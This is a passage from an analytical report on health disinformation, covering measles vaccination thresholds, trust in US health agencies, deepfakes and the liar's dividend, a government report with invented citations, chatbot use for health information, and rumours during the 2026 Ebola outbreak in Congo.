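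People can also become more willing to vaccinate when they see the disease nearby. During New Mexico's 99-case measles outbreak in 2025, uptake of the MMR vaccine rose by 55%, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). Some parents who had put off vaccination evidently had no fixed objection to it. Their response limits how far false claims can lower coverage, but it came only after the virus had arrived.

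### How a small fall can start an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects. An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1 and to die out when it is below. In its simplest form,

R = R0 × (1 − c × e)

Here R0 is the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune, c is vaccination coverage, and e is the vaccine's effectiveness, so c × e is the proportion of people the vaccine protects. CDC puts the effectiveness of two measles doses at 97%, so at 95% coverage the vaccine protects 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92% of people. If R0 is 12, the remaining 8% or so give an R of about 0.94, and the outbreak dies out.

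At 94.5% coverage, R is almost exactly 1, and at 93% it is about 1.17. Each percentage point of lost coverage adds roughly 0.12 to R. These figures assume an R0 of 12, the bottom of the commonly quoted range of 12 to 18, and depend heavily on that assumption.

| Coverage | R if R0 is 12 | R if R0 is 15 | R if R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| 94.5% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
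| 93% | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.76 |
| 92.4% (US kindergartners, 2025–2026) | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 1.91 | 2.29 |

Suppose a region has 95% coverage, and a disinformation campaign reaches 10% of its parents and cuts vaccination among them from 95% to 90%. Coverage across the region falls by a tenth of those 5 percentage points, to 94.5%, which is the threshold for an R0 of 12.

Outbreaks also get larger as R approaches 1. If R is 0.94, one imported case leads on average to a chain of about 17 cases, counting the first. If R is 0.6, as it would be at about 98% coverage, the average chain has two or three. The same half-point fall in coverage therefore has little effect on outbreak size in a region with 98% coverage, but a much larger effect in one with 95%.

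The campaign has a greater effect if it persuades the same number of parents but they all live in one district, because their children then meet. Coverage there falls to 90% and R rises to about 1.5, while the rest of the region stays at 95%. If the district has 10,000 children who mix only with one another, about 1,270 of them have no protection. The standard formula for the final size of an epidemic then gives about 760 cases, if nobody closes schools, isolates patients or vaccinates anyone during the outbreak.

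The 10% reach and the 5-point fall are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The experiment by Loomba and colleagues suggests a 5-point fall is possible in people's intentions to take a new vaccine, but not necessarily in actual uptake of an old one. The field studies of uptake described here concern material that people made, mostly before generative AI was in wide use, and none measured a fall of this size from AI-made content.

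The formula also leaves out people who are immune because they have had measles, and it assumes that everybody is in equally close contact. According to the formula, even 95% coverage would not stop measles with an R0 of 15, yet the United States kept its elimination status for a quarter of a century. Immunity among older people, and health departments that traced and isolated cases, presumably made up some of the difference. The formula is therefore better for showing how much a given fall in coverage changes the risk than for predicting whether a country will have an outbreak.

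### Measles in the United States and Canada

In the United States, the proportion of kindergartners with both MMR doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–2020 to 92.4% in 2025–2026. All but 11 states are now below 95%, according to Georgetown CCF. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that CDC had confirmed 6,943 measles cases for the year by 3 December 2026, about three times the 2025 total of 2,289. The count had risen by 904 in nine days. CDC listed 12 deaths, while state health departments counted at least 15. Some experts in ABC News' *Will the spread of measles in the US get worse* (2026) say the case count may also be too low.

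Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025, after more than 5,000 cases in a year, according to CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks*. The country had been free of endemic measles since 1998.

Case records suggest that unvaccinated people are unevenly distributed. Among 1,000 American kindergartners with 92.4% coverage, about 76 would lack full vaccination, and about 28 of the others would not be immune despite two doses. If the children mixed evenly and measles spread freely, vaccinated children would make up roughly a quarter of cases. But in 2026, people with two doses accounted for only 2% of American cases, and 96% occurred in people who were unvaccinated or whose status was unknown.

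The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the cases include adults and babies, and two doses may be more than 97% effective. But the gap is so wide that the virus must have spread mostly in places where coverage was far below the national average. Under the same assumptions, vaccinated people would make up 2% of cases in a community with about 40% coverage.

The geography of the cases fits this explanation. Todd County accounts for most of Minnesota's 245 cases. Outbreaks, which the CDC defines as three or more related cases, accounted for 95% of all US cases. North America's outbreaks began in close-knit communities of Mennonites, a Christian group, and then spread to other areas with low vaccination, according to *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026).

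These patterns do not show that false claims, let alone AI, caused the outbreaks. National vaccination coverage was already falling before AI-made text and video became common. Outbreaks in small communities also reveal a weakness in studies that measure exposure nationally, because a message too rare to change a national average may still reach people who share schools and churches. A campaign in a minority language would tend to reach such people together, which is one reason the ease of translating with AI may matter more than the ease of generating text.

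### Models that join rumours to disease

The threshold formula treats vaccination coverage as fixed, but in an epidemic opinions and infections affect each other. A frightening rumour can reduce vaccination, the disease then spreads, and seeing neighbours fall ill can persuade people to get vaccinated again. Researchers have built models that follow both processes together.

Most models of how beliefs affect epidemics begin with a standard epidemic model, which divides people into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and moves them between the groups at set rates. Researchers then divide people a second way, for example into those who believe a rumour and those who do not. Believers vaccinate less or take fewer precautions, so the number of believers changes how fast the disease spreads. In many models the number of cases also changes how fast people adopt or abandon the belief.

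*Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (2024) simulates a COVID-19 epidemic in the United States in which misinformed people catch and pass on the virus more easily. It uses social media data to estimate where misinformed people lived, and estimates of people's movements to work out who met whom. In the worst case, with a heavily misinformed population, an additional 14% of Americans became infected compared with the best case. This figure is the difference between two extreme scenarios and depends on an assumed effect of misinformation on behaviour, so it is not an estimate of how many infections misinformation caused in the actual pandemic.

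Other models examine who influences whom. *Opinion-Driven Vaccination and Epidemic Dynamics on Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) uses networks in which a few people have very many contacts, as a popular local pastor or teacher might, instead of assuming that everyone mixes evenly. Researchers can then study whether a campaign would do better to concentrate on those people. Casu, Quaresmini and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Dependence of Vaccine Adoption under Opinion Persuasion*, let people move away from a neighbour's view as well as towards it, and let each demographic group react differently to the same official message. They worked out the conditions under which the disease dies out. In their simulations, messages aimed at the right groups could bring the epidemic under control even when misinformation targeted particular groups.

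Clustering does not always make an epidemic worse in these models. A study by Nunner and colleagues, listed in the review *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (2025), found that infections can spread less when people mostly meet others with the same health habits. Careful people then protect one another, although the careless groups remain exposed. For measles, those exposed include babies in the unvaccinated groups, who are too young to have made any choice.

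Joint models are useful for working out which quantities matter, but they often assume the disputed step. Many treat belief in a rumour as something people catch from contacts, like a virus, an analogy that Camargo and Simon reject. In a model where sceptical people seek out rumours, a flood of new content would have a different effect, because the extra posts would mostly reach people who already agreed.

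The most important number is the rate at which people who see false claims become unwilling to vaccinate. The study of anti-vaccine tweets estimated it from county records in 2021, when most of the material was short posts by human users. The rate might be much higher for a long conversation with a chatbot, and the same or lower for an AI-made post in a crowded feed. To estimate these rates, researchers would need to link platforms' records of who saw which material to health services' clinic records of who was vaccinated afterwards.

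## Trust in health institutions and what AI does to it

How much lasting harm disinformation does by damaging trust in health authorities depends on how strongly trust affects epidemics.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Lancet, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as altitude, winter illness and population density. They then checked which of 28 measures of health systems, government and society were associated with the remaining differences.

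Countries' official pandemic preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infections, but trust in government and trust in other people did. Trust in government, measured in two international surveys, accounted for about 7% of the variation in infections. Trust in other people, measured as the share who agreed that "most people can be trusted", accounted for about 17%. Trust in science had no statistically significant link.

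Denmark ranks higher for trust than about three quarters of countries. If people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, the researchers estimate that there might have been 13% fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty range 6–18%). If they had trusted other people at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer (24–51%). In richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates. Neither was associated with the proportion of infected people who died, perhaps because trust affects whether people take precautions more than how well hospitals treat them.

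The Danish comparison assumes that trust caused the differences, which a comparison between countries cannot prove. Countries where people trust one another less also tend to have more inequality and corruption. The study tested each factor separately, so some of the differences it attributes to trust may be due to those. Some of the trust surveys also date from 2020 or 2021, when a badly handled epidemic could already have reduced trust.

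Other research addresses some of these doubts. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used American surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found that higher trust in other people went with fewer COVID-19 deaths. Because the surveys came before the pandemic, it cannot have lowered the trust they measured, although inequality could still explain both. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with more trust in health workers also had more complete COVID-19 records. Better records would raise those countries' case counts, so differences in record-keeping are unlikely to have created the link between trust and fewer cases. Bollyky and colleagues also cite surveys from Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their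 distance and accept vaccines.

### Whom Americans trust about health

Americans' trust in the CDC is at or near its lowest recorded level, but surveys differ widely on how many people still trust it. Pollsters asked about it in different ways in *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2026) and in surveys by the health research organisation KFF (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and Gallup (Adkins, 2026).

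| Survey in 2026 | Question about the CDC | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March–April | Trust its health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| KFF, published July | Trust it at least "a fair amount" for reliable health information | 51% | 58% | 49% |
| Annenberg, August | Confident that it gives trustworthy information | 61% | – | – |
| Gallup, September (Adkins) | Rate its performance excellent or good | 26% | 20% | 32% |

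The Harvard and KFF polls even differ on which party trusts the CDC more. Some Democrats may think most of the agency's information is still reliable but reject its current recommendations. The order of the Harvard poll's questions may also have made the answers more partisan, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (2026).

Surveys show trends in trust more clearly than its absolute level. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who rated the CDC positively fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021, and the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 16%. The overall figure then barely moved until 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the share fell from 65% to 20% among Democrats and rose from 19% to 32% among Republicans.

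Trust in doctors has held up better. In the Annenberg survey, 87% were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other provider gave trustworthy information, about the same as in 2024. The gap in confidence between providers and the federal agencies had grown from about 15 points to about 27. Asked about the decline in trust in December 2025, Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cited a study in JAMA Network Open by Perlis and colleagues (2024), which found that the share of adults with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

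Makary suggested in reply that Americans were losing faith in medicine as a whole. But the Annenberg researchers point out that most of the decline came during the pandemic, and that trust in providers has been fairly flat since 2023. The two results are also compatible, because people can trust their own doctor more than the profession. In the Annenberg survey, only 46% were "very confident" even in their own doctor.

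Trust in other sources lies in between. In the Harvard poll, 70% trusted their local health department's recommendations and 66% their state's, down from about 80% for each a year earlier. Pew Research Center found that 77% of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, compared with 27% for elected officials, according to KFF. Confidence in scientists was 87% in April 2020.

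*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) found moderately high trust in scientists worldwide, averaging 3.62 on a five-point scale. Belief in the importance of vaccines is a different measure. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in 2023 that the share of people who thought vaccines important for children had fallen during the pandemic in 52 of 55 countries. The exceptions were China, India and Mexico. Americans' political disputes cannot explain such a widespread fall.

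### Why trust changed

In February 2022, SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues asked 4,208 American adults why they did or did not trust public health agencies. Their paper, *Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (2023), reports that people with less trust mainly said that politics influenced the agencies' advice and that the advice was inconsistent. The least trusting also complained of excessive restrictions and the influence of private companies. Some of these criticisms had a basis in fact: American officials discouraged the public from wearing masks early in 2020, for example, and then recommended them in April.

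The evidence on closures is mixed. Bol and colleagues compared western Europeans who answered a survey just before and just after their country's first lockdown, and found that lockdowns increased trust in government. The survey took place in spring 2020, when many people welcomed protection, and resentment of long school closures may have built up later.

By 2026, Americans had different complaints. In the Harvard poll, 68% thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, and 61% thought the government had cut programmes too much. These are people's own explanations, and they may not know what changed their minds. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a wider fall in trust in federal information, on subjects from the economy to elections.

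The timing suggests that AI has not been a major cause of falling trust so far. The CDC's rating in Gallup polls stayed at 40–41% from 2021 to 2024, when chatbots and image generators came into wide use. It fell again after a change of government, and ratings among Democrats and Republicans then moved in opposite directions. An influence that affected all Americans alike could not have produced that split. AI-made content aimed at one party could have contributed, but a new health secretary with a long record of opposing vaccines is a more obvious explanation.

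Losing trust in an agency does not always mean rejecting its older advice. Trust in the CDC's recommendations fell by 27 points in the Harvard polls, but 77% of adults still supported requiring vaccination for school. The share who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell by only 6 points, to 57%, which is above its 2019 level of 54%. Loss of trust may be more dangerous with a new disease, when people have no experience of the vaccine and must rely more on whoever recommends it.

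### Fake officials and fake neighbours

A deepfake of a health minister could reduce trust in the ministry in two ways. Viewers might believe the clip and think worse of the minister, or they might learn that it was fake and become less sure of the minister's real announcements.

Researchers have measured both effects only in politics. The Dutch deepfake hurt the politician but not the party, so a fake of one official may do little harm to a whole ministry. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left people uncertain more often than they misled them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. A series of such fakes might erode trust in a health agency over months, but this remains conjecture.

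An impersonator also gains more by imitating someone people trust. Far more Americans trust their own doctor than the CDC, so a fake doctor is probably more useful to a fraudster than a fake CDC director. This fits the cases fact-checkers have found, in which sellers mostly impersonated doctors and academics.

Bollyky and colleagues found that infections were more strongly linked to trust in other people than to trust in government, though most worries about AI and trust concern governments. AI could damage trust in other people too. If members of a parents' group discovered that a dozen of its friendliest accounts were AI, they might begin to doubt the real parents, including the nurse who had been answering questions about measles. Nobody has shown this happening in a health crisis, but AI swarms could do this harm even if their arguments persuade no one.

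### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist. Suppose a recording shows an official admitting that a ministry hid Ebola cases. Before hearing it, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the ministry hid cases, a 20% chance that such a recording would emerge if it had, and a 1% chance that someone would forge one if it had not. The recording should then make the listener about 95% sure that the ministry hid cases. If easier forgery raises the 1% to 10%, the listener should be only 67% sure, so the official's denial becomes more believable even though the recording is genuine.

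People were already disputing whether recordings were real before the current generation of AI. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, mentions a mayor who called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were real. It also describes Tesla's lawyers arguing that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes.

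In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched real political scandals, followed by responses that the researchers had written. In some responses, the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician urged supporters to rally against opponents.

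Both versions of the denial increased support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. But this applied mainly to scandals that people read about, and the denials were largely ineffective against video, as Williamson explains in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media, and in another experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

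Video may not keep this advantage. The same researchers' 2024 commentary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, described the weakness of such claims against video as the "current" position. AI-made video has since become far more convincing and common, so viewers may now find the excuse easier to accept. Testing that would require repeating the experiments with people who have grown used to AI-made video.

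None of the experiments concerned health. In a health crisis, a ministry could use the tactic to dismiss a genuine leak about a vaccine's side effects, and people who deny an epidemic could use it to dismiss genuine footage of crowded wards. In March 2020, Americans who thought COVID-19 was a hoax filmed quiet hospital entrances and presented the clips as proof that reports of full wards were false. They did this without AI, but a belief that any footage could be AI-made would have given them a simpler argument.

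### Warnings that make people doubt true reports

Health agencies and teachers often respond to fakes by warning people about them, but these warnings can also make people doubt real material. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help them identify the manipulated videos, and it made them more likely to think the videos they saw were fake, even when they were real.

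In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect with written claims. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three interventions reduced belief in false information, but also in accurate information.

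A warning about disinformation can reduce belief in accurate posts more than in false ones, because most of what people see is true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 health posts a person sees are accurate, and that a warning cuts the chance of believing a false post from 40% to 30% and an accurate one from 80% to 77%. For every 100 posts, the person then believes an average of 0.5 fewer false posts and nearly 3 fewer accurate ones. The warning may still be worthwhile if the false posts are much more dangerous, as a fake cure for measles would be. It would do more good if it named the particular claim or method, so that readers had less reason to doubt everything else.

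These experiments measured what people thought soon after seeing a warning, so they do not show whether years of hearing about deepfakes make people ignore a real evacuation notice or vaccine recall. The light-touch warning that helped people resist a persuasive chatbot may similarly make them resist one that is correct.

### An official report with invented studies

Health authorities can also lose trust through their own use of AI. In May 2025 a White House commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on chronic disease in children. A week later, reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told them she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety listed under her name.

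The Washington Post then found that web links in some footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's software leaves on citations. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. Officials did not say whether staff had used AI. The tags are strong evidence that somebody used it, but they do not show who wrote the false references or how much of the report came from a chatbot.

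An invented reference does more damage than an ordinary mistake because references let readers check a claim for themselves. A parent who doubts the government can look up a real study, or ask a doctor to. If the study does not exist, the parent can only take the government's word for the claim. People can also truthfully cite the error as an example of official carelessness.

How much the report reduced trust is unknown. The two Harvard polls that found the 27-point fall in trust in the CDC took place before and after the report was published, in March 2025 and in March and April 2026. But over the same period the government dismissed the CDC's director, rewrote the agency's page on vaccines and autism, and cut back the recommended childhood vaccines. The report also came from a White House commission rather than the CDC. Its effect was probably small compared with that of these decisions,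 since many Americans never heard about the footnotes. It is still the clearest example of the danger Simon described, that governments could lose trust by using AI carelessly.

### Chatbots instead of agencies

KFF's June 2026 poll found that 29% of American adults asked chatbots about their health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. People may come to trust chatbots by using them, or may use them because they already trust them.

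Doctors remain well ahead of chatbots as a source of health information. In the June poll, 80% were confident that they could tell whether information from a doctor was true, compared with 56% for a chatbot. In March, 80% had sought health information from a professional in the past year, while 32% had asked AI. Among those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor. For most people, chatbots therefore add to medical advice rather than replace it.

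The exceptions are people who have trouble getting care. Among adults under 30 who used AI for health information, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. In an outbreak, these people might depend on a chatbot's answer about whether to isolate or get tested.

It is harder to tell whether chatbots are replacing health agencies, because pollsters did not ask users what they would otherwise have consulted. A chatbot can pass on an agency's advice, including its errors, to people who would never visit the agency's website. A chatbot that gives the CDC priority over other sources would now repeat the agency's doubts about the finding that vaccines do not cause autism, while one that relies on the wider research would contradict the CDC. The developer's choice of sources could therefore matter more as the agencies become less reliable.

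A source can influence people who say they distrust it. In a 2024 survey published as a research letter in JAMA and described by KFF, 78% of social media users believed that health information on social media was false or misleading, yet 21.6% had made at least one health decision because of it. The same could be true of chatbots, so low trust in them may not protect people much from wrong answers.

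### When distrust comes first

People who often ask AI about their health are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. In KFF's poll on vaccine myths (2026), 35% of people who asked AI about their health at least weekly thought it was probably or definitely true that the MMR vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. Among people who used social media for health weekly, 37% believed the claim, compared with 16% of those who never did.

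Distrust could produce such a gap without chatbots changing anybody's mind, if people who distrust doctors are more likely both to believe the autism claim and to ask chatbots. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 adults distrust doctors, and half of them believe the claim, compared with 15% of the other 800. If 40% of the distrustful people and 15% of the rest ask a chatbot every week, there are 200 weekly users, of whom 58 (29%) believe the claim. Among the 800 who do not use chatbots weekly, 162 (about 20%) believe it.

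The same poll supports this explanation. About one adult in six had no health provider they trusted to answer their questions. Of these, 46% thought it probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those who had a provider they trusted. People can also adopt beliefs to justify what they have already done. Parents who had skipped or delayed their children's vaccines were more likely than others to believe the autism claim (57% compared with 30%), but some of them may have missed an appointment before they came to believe it.

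Experiments give some reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots spread conspiracy beliefs, since conversations in which the AI argued for the evidence-based view usually weakened those beliefs. But a user who asks a leading question may get a different conversation from the ones researchers designed. To learn whether chatbots reduce trust in health institutions or people turn to chatbots after losing that trust, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and see which change came first.

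Some distrust is also justified. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it, rather than to trust more. Black men who avoided doctors after the Tuskegee study came to light were responding to a real betrayal, even though avoiding care harmed them. A parent who stopped relying on the CDC's page about autism after November 2025 would have been right to do so. A survey would record this as a loss of trust, just as if the parent had believed a rumour.

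If a health agency used a persuasive chatbot to raise trust in itself without improving, people would be worse informed about it. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested descriptions of a vaccine on Americans and Danes. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing. An agency that judged its chatbot only by how many people agreed to be vaccinated this month could therefore choose messages that lower trust in it, which would hurt it in the next epidemic.

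People with good reason to distrust a national agency still need advice in an outbreak. Most Americans can ask a doctor they trust or a local health department. But adults without a trusted provider are more likely to lack health insurance (36%, compared with 7% of adults with a trusted provider), and correcting false claims will not get them a doctor.

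## What happened in the outbreaks of 2026

The Ebola epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo tests the three positions on AI. If AI makes health disinformation much worse, AI-made claims should have reached people there and turned some against health workers. If distrust and politics matter more, the rumours should resemble those of earlier outbreaks and follow real grievances. If AI strengthens the public response, somebody should have used it to answer the rumours. The evidence fits the sceptics best, but it is weakest on private messages and AI-written text, which are the hardest to monitor.

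### From eight confirmed cases to more than 12,000

The first suspected case, in late April, was a health worker, according to PolitiFact (2026). On 5 May WHO received an alert about an illness that was killing many people around Mongbwalu, a mining town in Ituri province. Laboratory staff identified Ebola on 15 May, according to *Ebola Business* (2026) by Insecurity Insight, an organisation that tracks attacks on aid and health workers. Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, caused the outbreak.

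WHO declared an international emergency that weekend. At that point Ituri had only eight confirmed cases but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026), a study for a German political foundation. The virus had therefore been spreading for weeks.

The later counts come from WHO's notice series *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Kabumba and Adetayo's *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026), and Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026).

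| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths among them | New cases per day since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 83 | 9 | – | WHO |
| 3 June | 363 | 62 | 22 | Kabumba and Adetayo |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | 57 | WHO |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 81 | WHO |
| 24 November | 12,021 | 5,904 | 67 | Xinhua |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 66 | WHO |

By the end of July the outbreak had passed 3,317 cases, the total for the 2018–2020 outbreak, which had been the country's largest. It is still less than half the size of the West African epidemic of 2014, which infected more than 28,000 people. By December the Congolese outbreak had reached 69 health zones (the districts through which Congo runs its health services) in eight provinces, and the virus was still spreading in 44 of them. More than 90% of recent cases were in Ituri and North Kivu.

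The number of new Ebola cases per day has been roughly steady since September, which suggests that the reproduction number is close to 1 if health teams are still finding the same share of cases. Ebola takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so daily cases would double in about three and a half months if each case infected 1.1 others, and halve in about three months if each infected 0.9. A fairly small change in how many people report symptoms or accept safe burials could therefore decide whether the epidemic grows or shrinks, so false claims could matter even if they account for little of its size.

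### Burned tents and empty coffins

The main false claims in the affected areas were that Ebola did not exist, that health workers were deliberately infecting people or harvesting their organs, and that the response was a scheme to make money, according to *As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde* (Silva and Mwai, 2026), an investigation by the fact-checking unit BBC Verify. By July the unit had identified 12 incidents in which residents resisted Ebola measures, and had verified seven of them with footage from social media. The true number is probably higher, because attacks in remote areas may go unreported.

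In June a crowd at a cemetery in Bunia, Ituri's capital, attacked a Red Cross burial team and injured four volunteers. One of them, Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, said people beat him with shovels and machetes. The crowd wanted to open the coffin because of a rumour, spread locally and online, that it was empty. People could check this only by opening the coffin, and the body inside may be highly infectious. Officials denied the rumour on the radio, but a denial does little to persuade people who think officials are lying. Letting relatives watch from a safe distance as the team closes the coffin might persuade them more effectively.

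The first serious attack came six days after officials announced the outbreak. Insecurity Insight's *There is no Ebola in the Congo* (2026) describes how a local footballer died at a hospital in Rwampara, near Bunia, and staff refused to release the body. His parents insisted he had died of typhoid. Protesters set fire to six isolation tents. Six patients fled, three of them with confirmed Ebola, and health workers later found them all. Within two days, unidentified people burned the tents in Mongbwalu, and 13 of the 28 patients with suspected Ebola there went missing.

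Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026) lists six more incidents between 15 and 20 June. Residents of Bunia destroyed a treatment centre. In Beni, a city in North Kivu, residents stoned and beat two health workers who had come to disinfect a dead patient's home. The residents reportedly accused them of inventing the disease for money. On 1 July people burned down another treatment centre, in Bafwabango. Local media reported that a police officer died in clashes there over the body of a suspected Ebola patient.

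These incidents also had causes other than false claims. In Butembo, armed men abducted a six-year-old girl with Ebola and her mother from a hospital, but the two later turned up at an Ebola treatment centre about 18 kilometres away. In Ituri, armed groups briefly kidnapped five response workers, perhaps more because of the war than because of rumours. At Rwampara, a family disputed a relative's diagnosis and wanted the body back. Claims that aid groups had invented the epidemic also appeared in reports of the attack there, but the burial dispute alone could have started the attack.

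Insecurity Insight recorded 49 arson attacks on Ebola facilities during the 2018–2020 outbreak, before generative AI was in wide use.

### Missed contacts and deaths at home

To stop Ebola, health workers find everyone who has been in contact with a patient, check them for three weeks and isolate those who fall ill. In June they were tracing only 62% of known contacts, according to DevelopmentAid's *The second epidemic* (2026). In October and November the weekly follow-up rate was between 79% and 84%, below WHO's target of 95%. Neither figure includes contacts whom nobody has named. *In the DRC fighting Ebola means fighting rumours* (Kahondwa, 2026) warns that rumours can keep both patients and contacts hidden from health teams.

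Many patients still die outside treatment centres. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) reports that 25 of the 40 deaths officials reported for 1 December happened in the community. These people were probably near their families when they were most infectious, and their relatives may have touched the bodies. One day's count is a small sample, and it does not show why the patients were at home. Some may have feared treatment centres or had no safe way to reach one.

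WHO's reasons for the gaps in contact tracing include insecurity, lack of money and transport, poor mobile networks, people moving around, displacement and community fear. False claims contribute only to the fear, which also comes from war and grief.

The charity ActionAid reported in June that one in three people at the epicentre did not believe Ebola was real. But the rate of contact tracing suggests that many people cooperated despite their doubts, as some had in Guinea a decade earlier.

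### War, a late start and no vaccine

Four other causes could explain much of the epidemic's size without any false claims.

The virus was detected late. By mid-May it had already killed perhaps 80 people, and health workers could not quickly catch up with its spread. The delay also fed rumours, because people were confused when officials suddenly announced hundreds of suspected cases. Kabumba and Adetayo report that many dismissed the news as a "Western conspiracy".

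There is also no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus. In 2018–2020 health workers could give Ervebo, a vaccine that works against the more common Ebola species, to patients' contacts. In August, WHO (2026) wrote that nobody knew whether Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo virus, and planned a trial. Vaccine refusal could not have caused the early spread, because there was no vaccine to offer, but attitudes to vaccines may matter later. Samson Gerson, a 52-year-old father of seven in Bunia, told Kabumba and Adetayo that he would rather die than be vaccinated.

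Officials mention armed conflict more than any other cause. Fighting displaces patients and their contacts and makes it dangerous for health workers to visit them. In November, WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, blamed conflict, displacement and poor access to care when they asked for about $1.58 billion for the next stage of the response across the continent.

The last cause is the conduct of authorities and aid organisations. Women accused aid workers of sexual exploitation during the 2018–2020 response, and a commission appointed by WHO found in 2021 that some of the accused had worked for WHO. In 2026, health workers said they had gone five or six months without pay, and doctors went on strike. Gerson thought the response was about money partly because, he said, his local hospital did not separate Ebola patients from people with flu. If he was right about the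 hospital, that was a real failure, but it does not show that anyone was profiting.

Officials also made mistakes that fed the rumours. After the Rwampara attack, the communications minister, Patrick Muyaya, posted that no patient had fled, and later had to correct this. Officials told the public that there was no treatment for this virus, then announced that patients had recovered. Doctors can keep some patients alive with fluids and other care while their bodies fight the infection, but people who had not heard this asked what had cured the patients. Some concluded that officials were hiding a medicine.

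Nobody has worked out how many infections each cause accounts for, and the causes make one another worse. A family that has fled fighting is harder to trace, and people who have seen their nurses go unpaid may be more likely to believe that somebody is stealing the money.

### The search for AI-made claims

The available monitoring reports document no AI-made item about Ebola that spread widely in Congo. Insecurity Insight's briefings for 18–24 May and 9–22 June cover 5,929 public posts and 9,388 comments from accounts in the country, and mention none. WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026), which summarises the rumours and questions that WHO's African monitoring team was following, does not list one among its main concerns.

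The clearest mention of AI comes from Nehring and Sittig. They write that when WHO declared the emergency, "AI-powered conspiracy channels" in the United States were among the accounts that posted false claims about a laboratory origin, a planned outbreak or a hidden cure. According to them, the accounts mainly addressed Americans, and none of the posts drew a significant number of views, shares or likes. They do not say how many of these channels there were or how the channels used AI.

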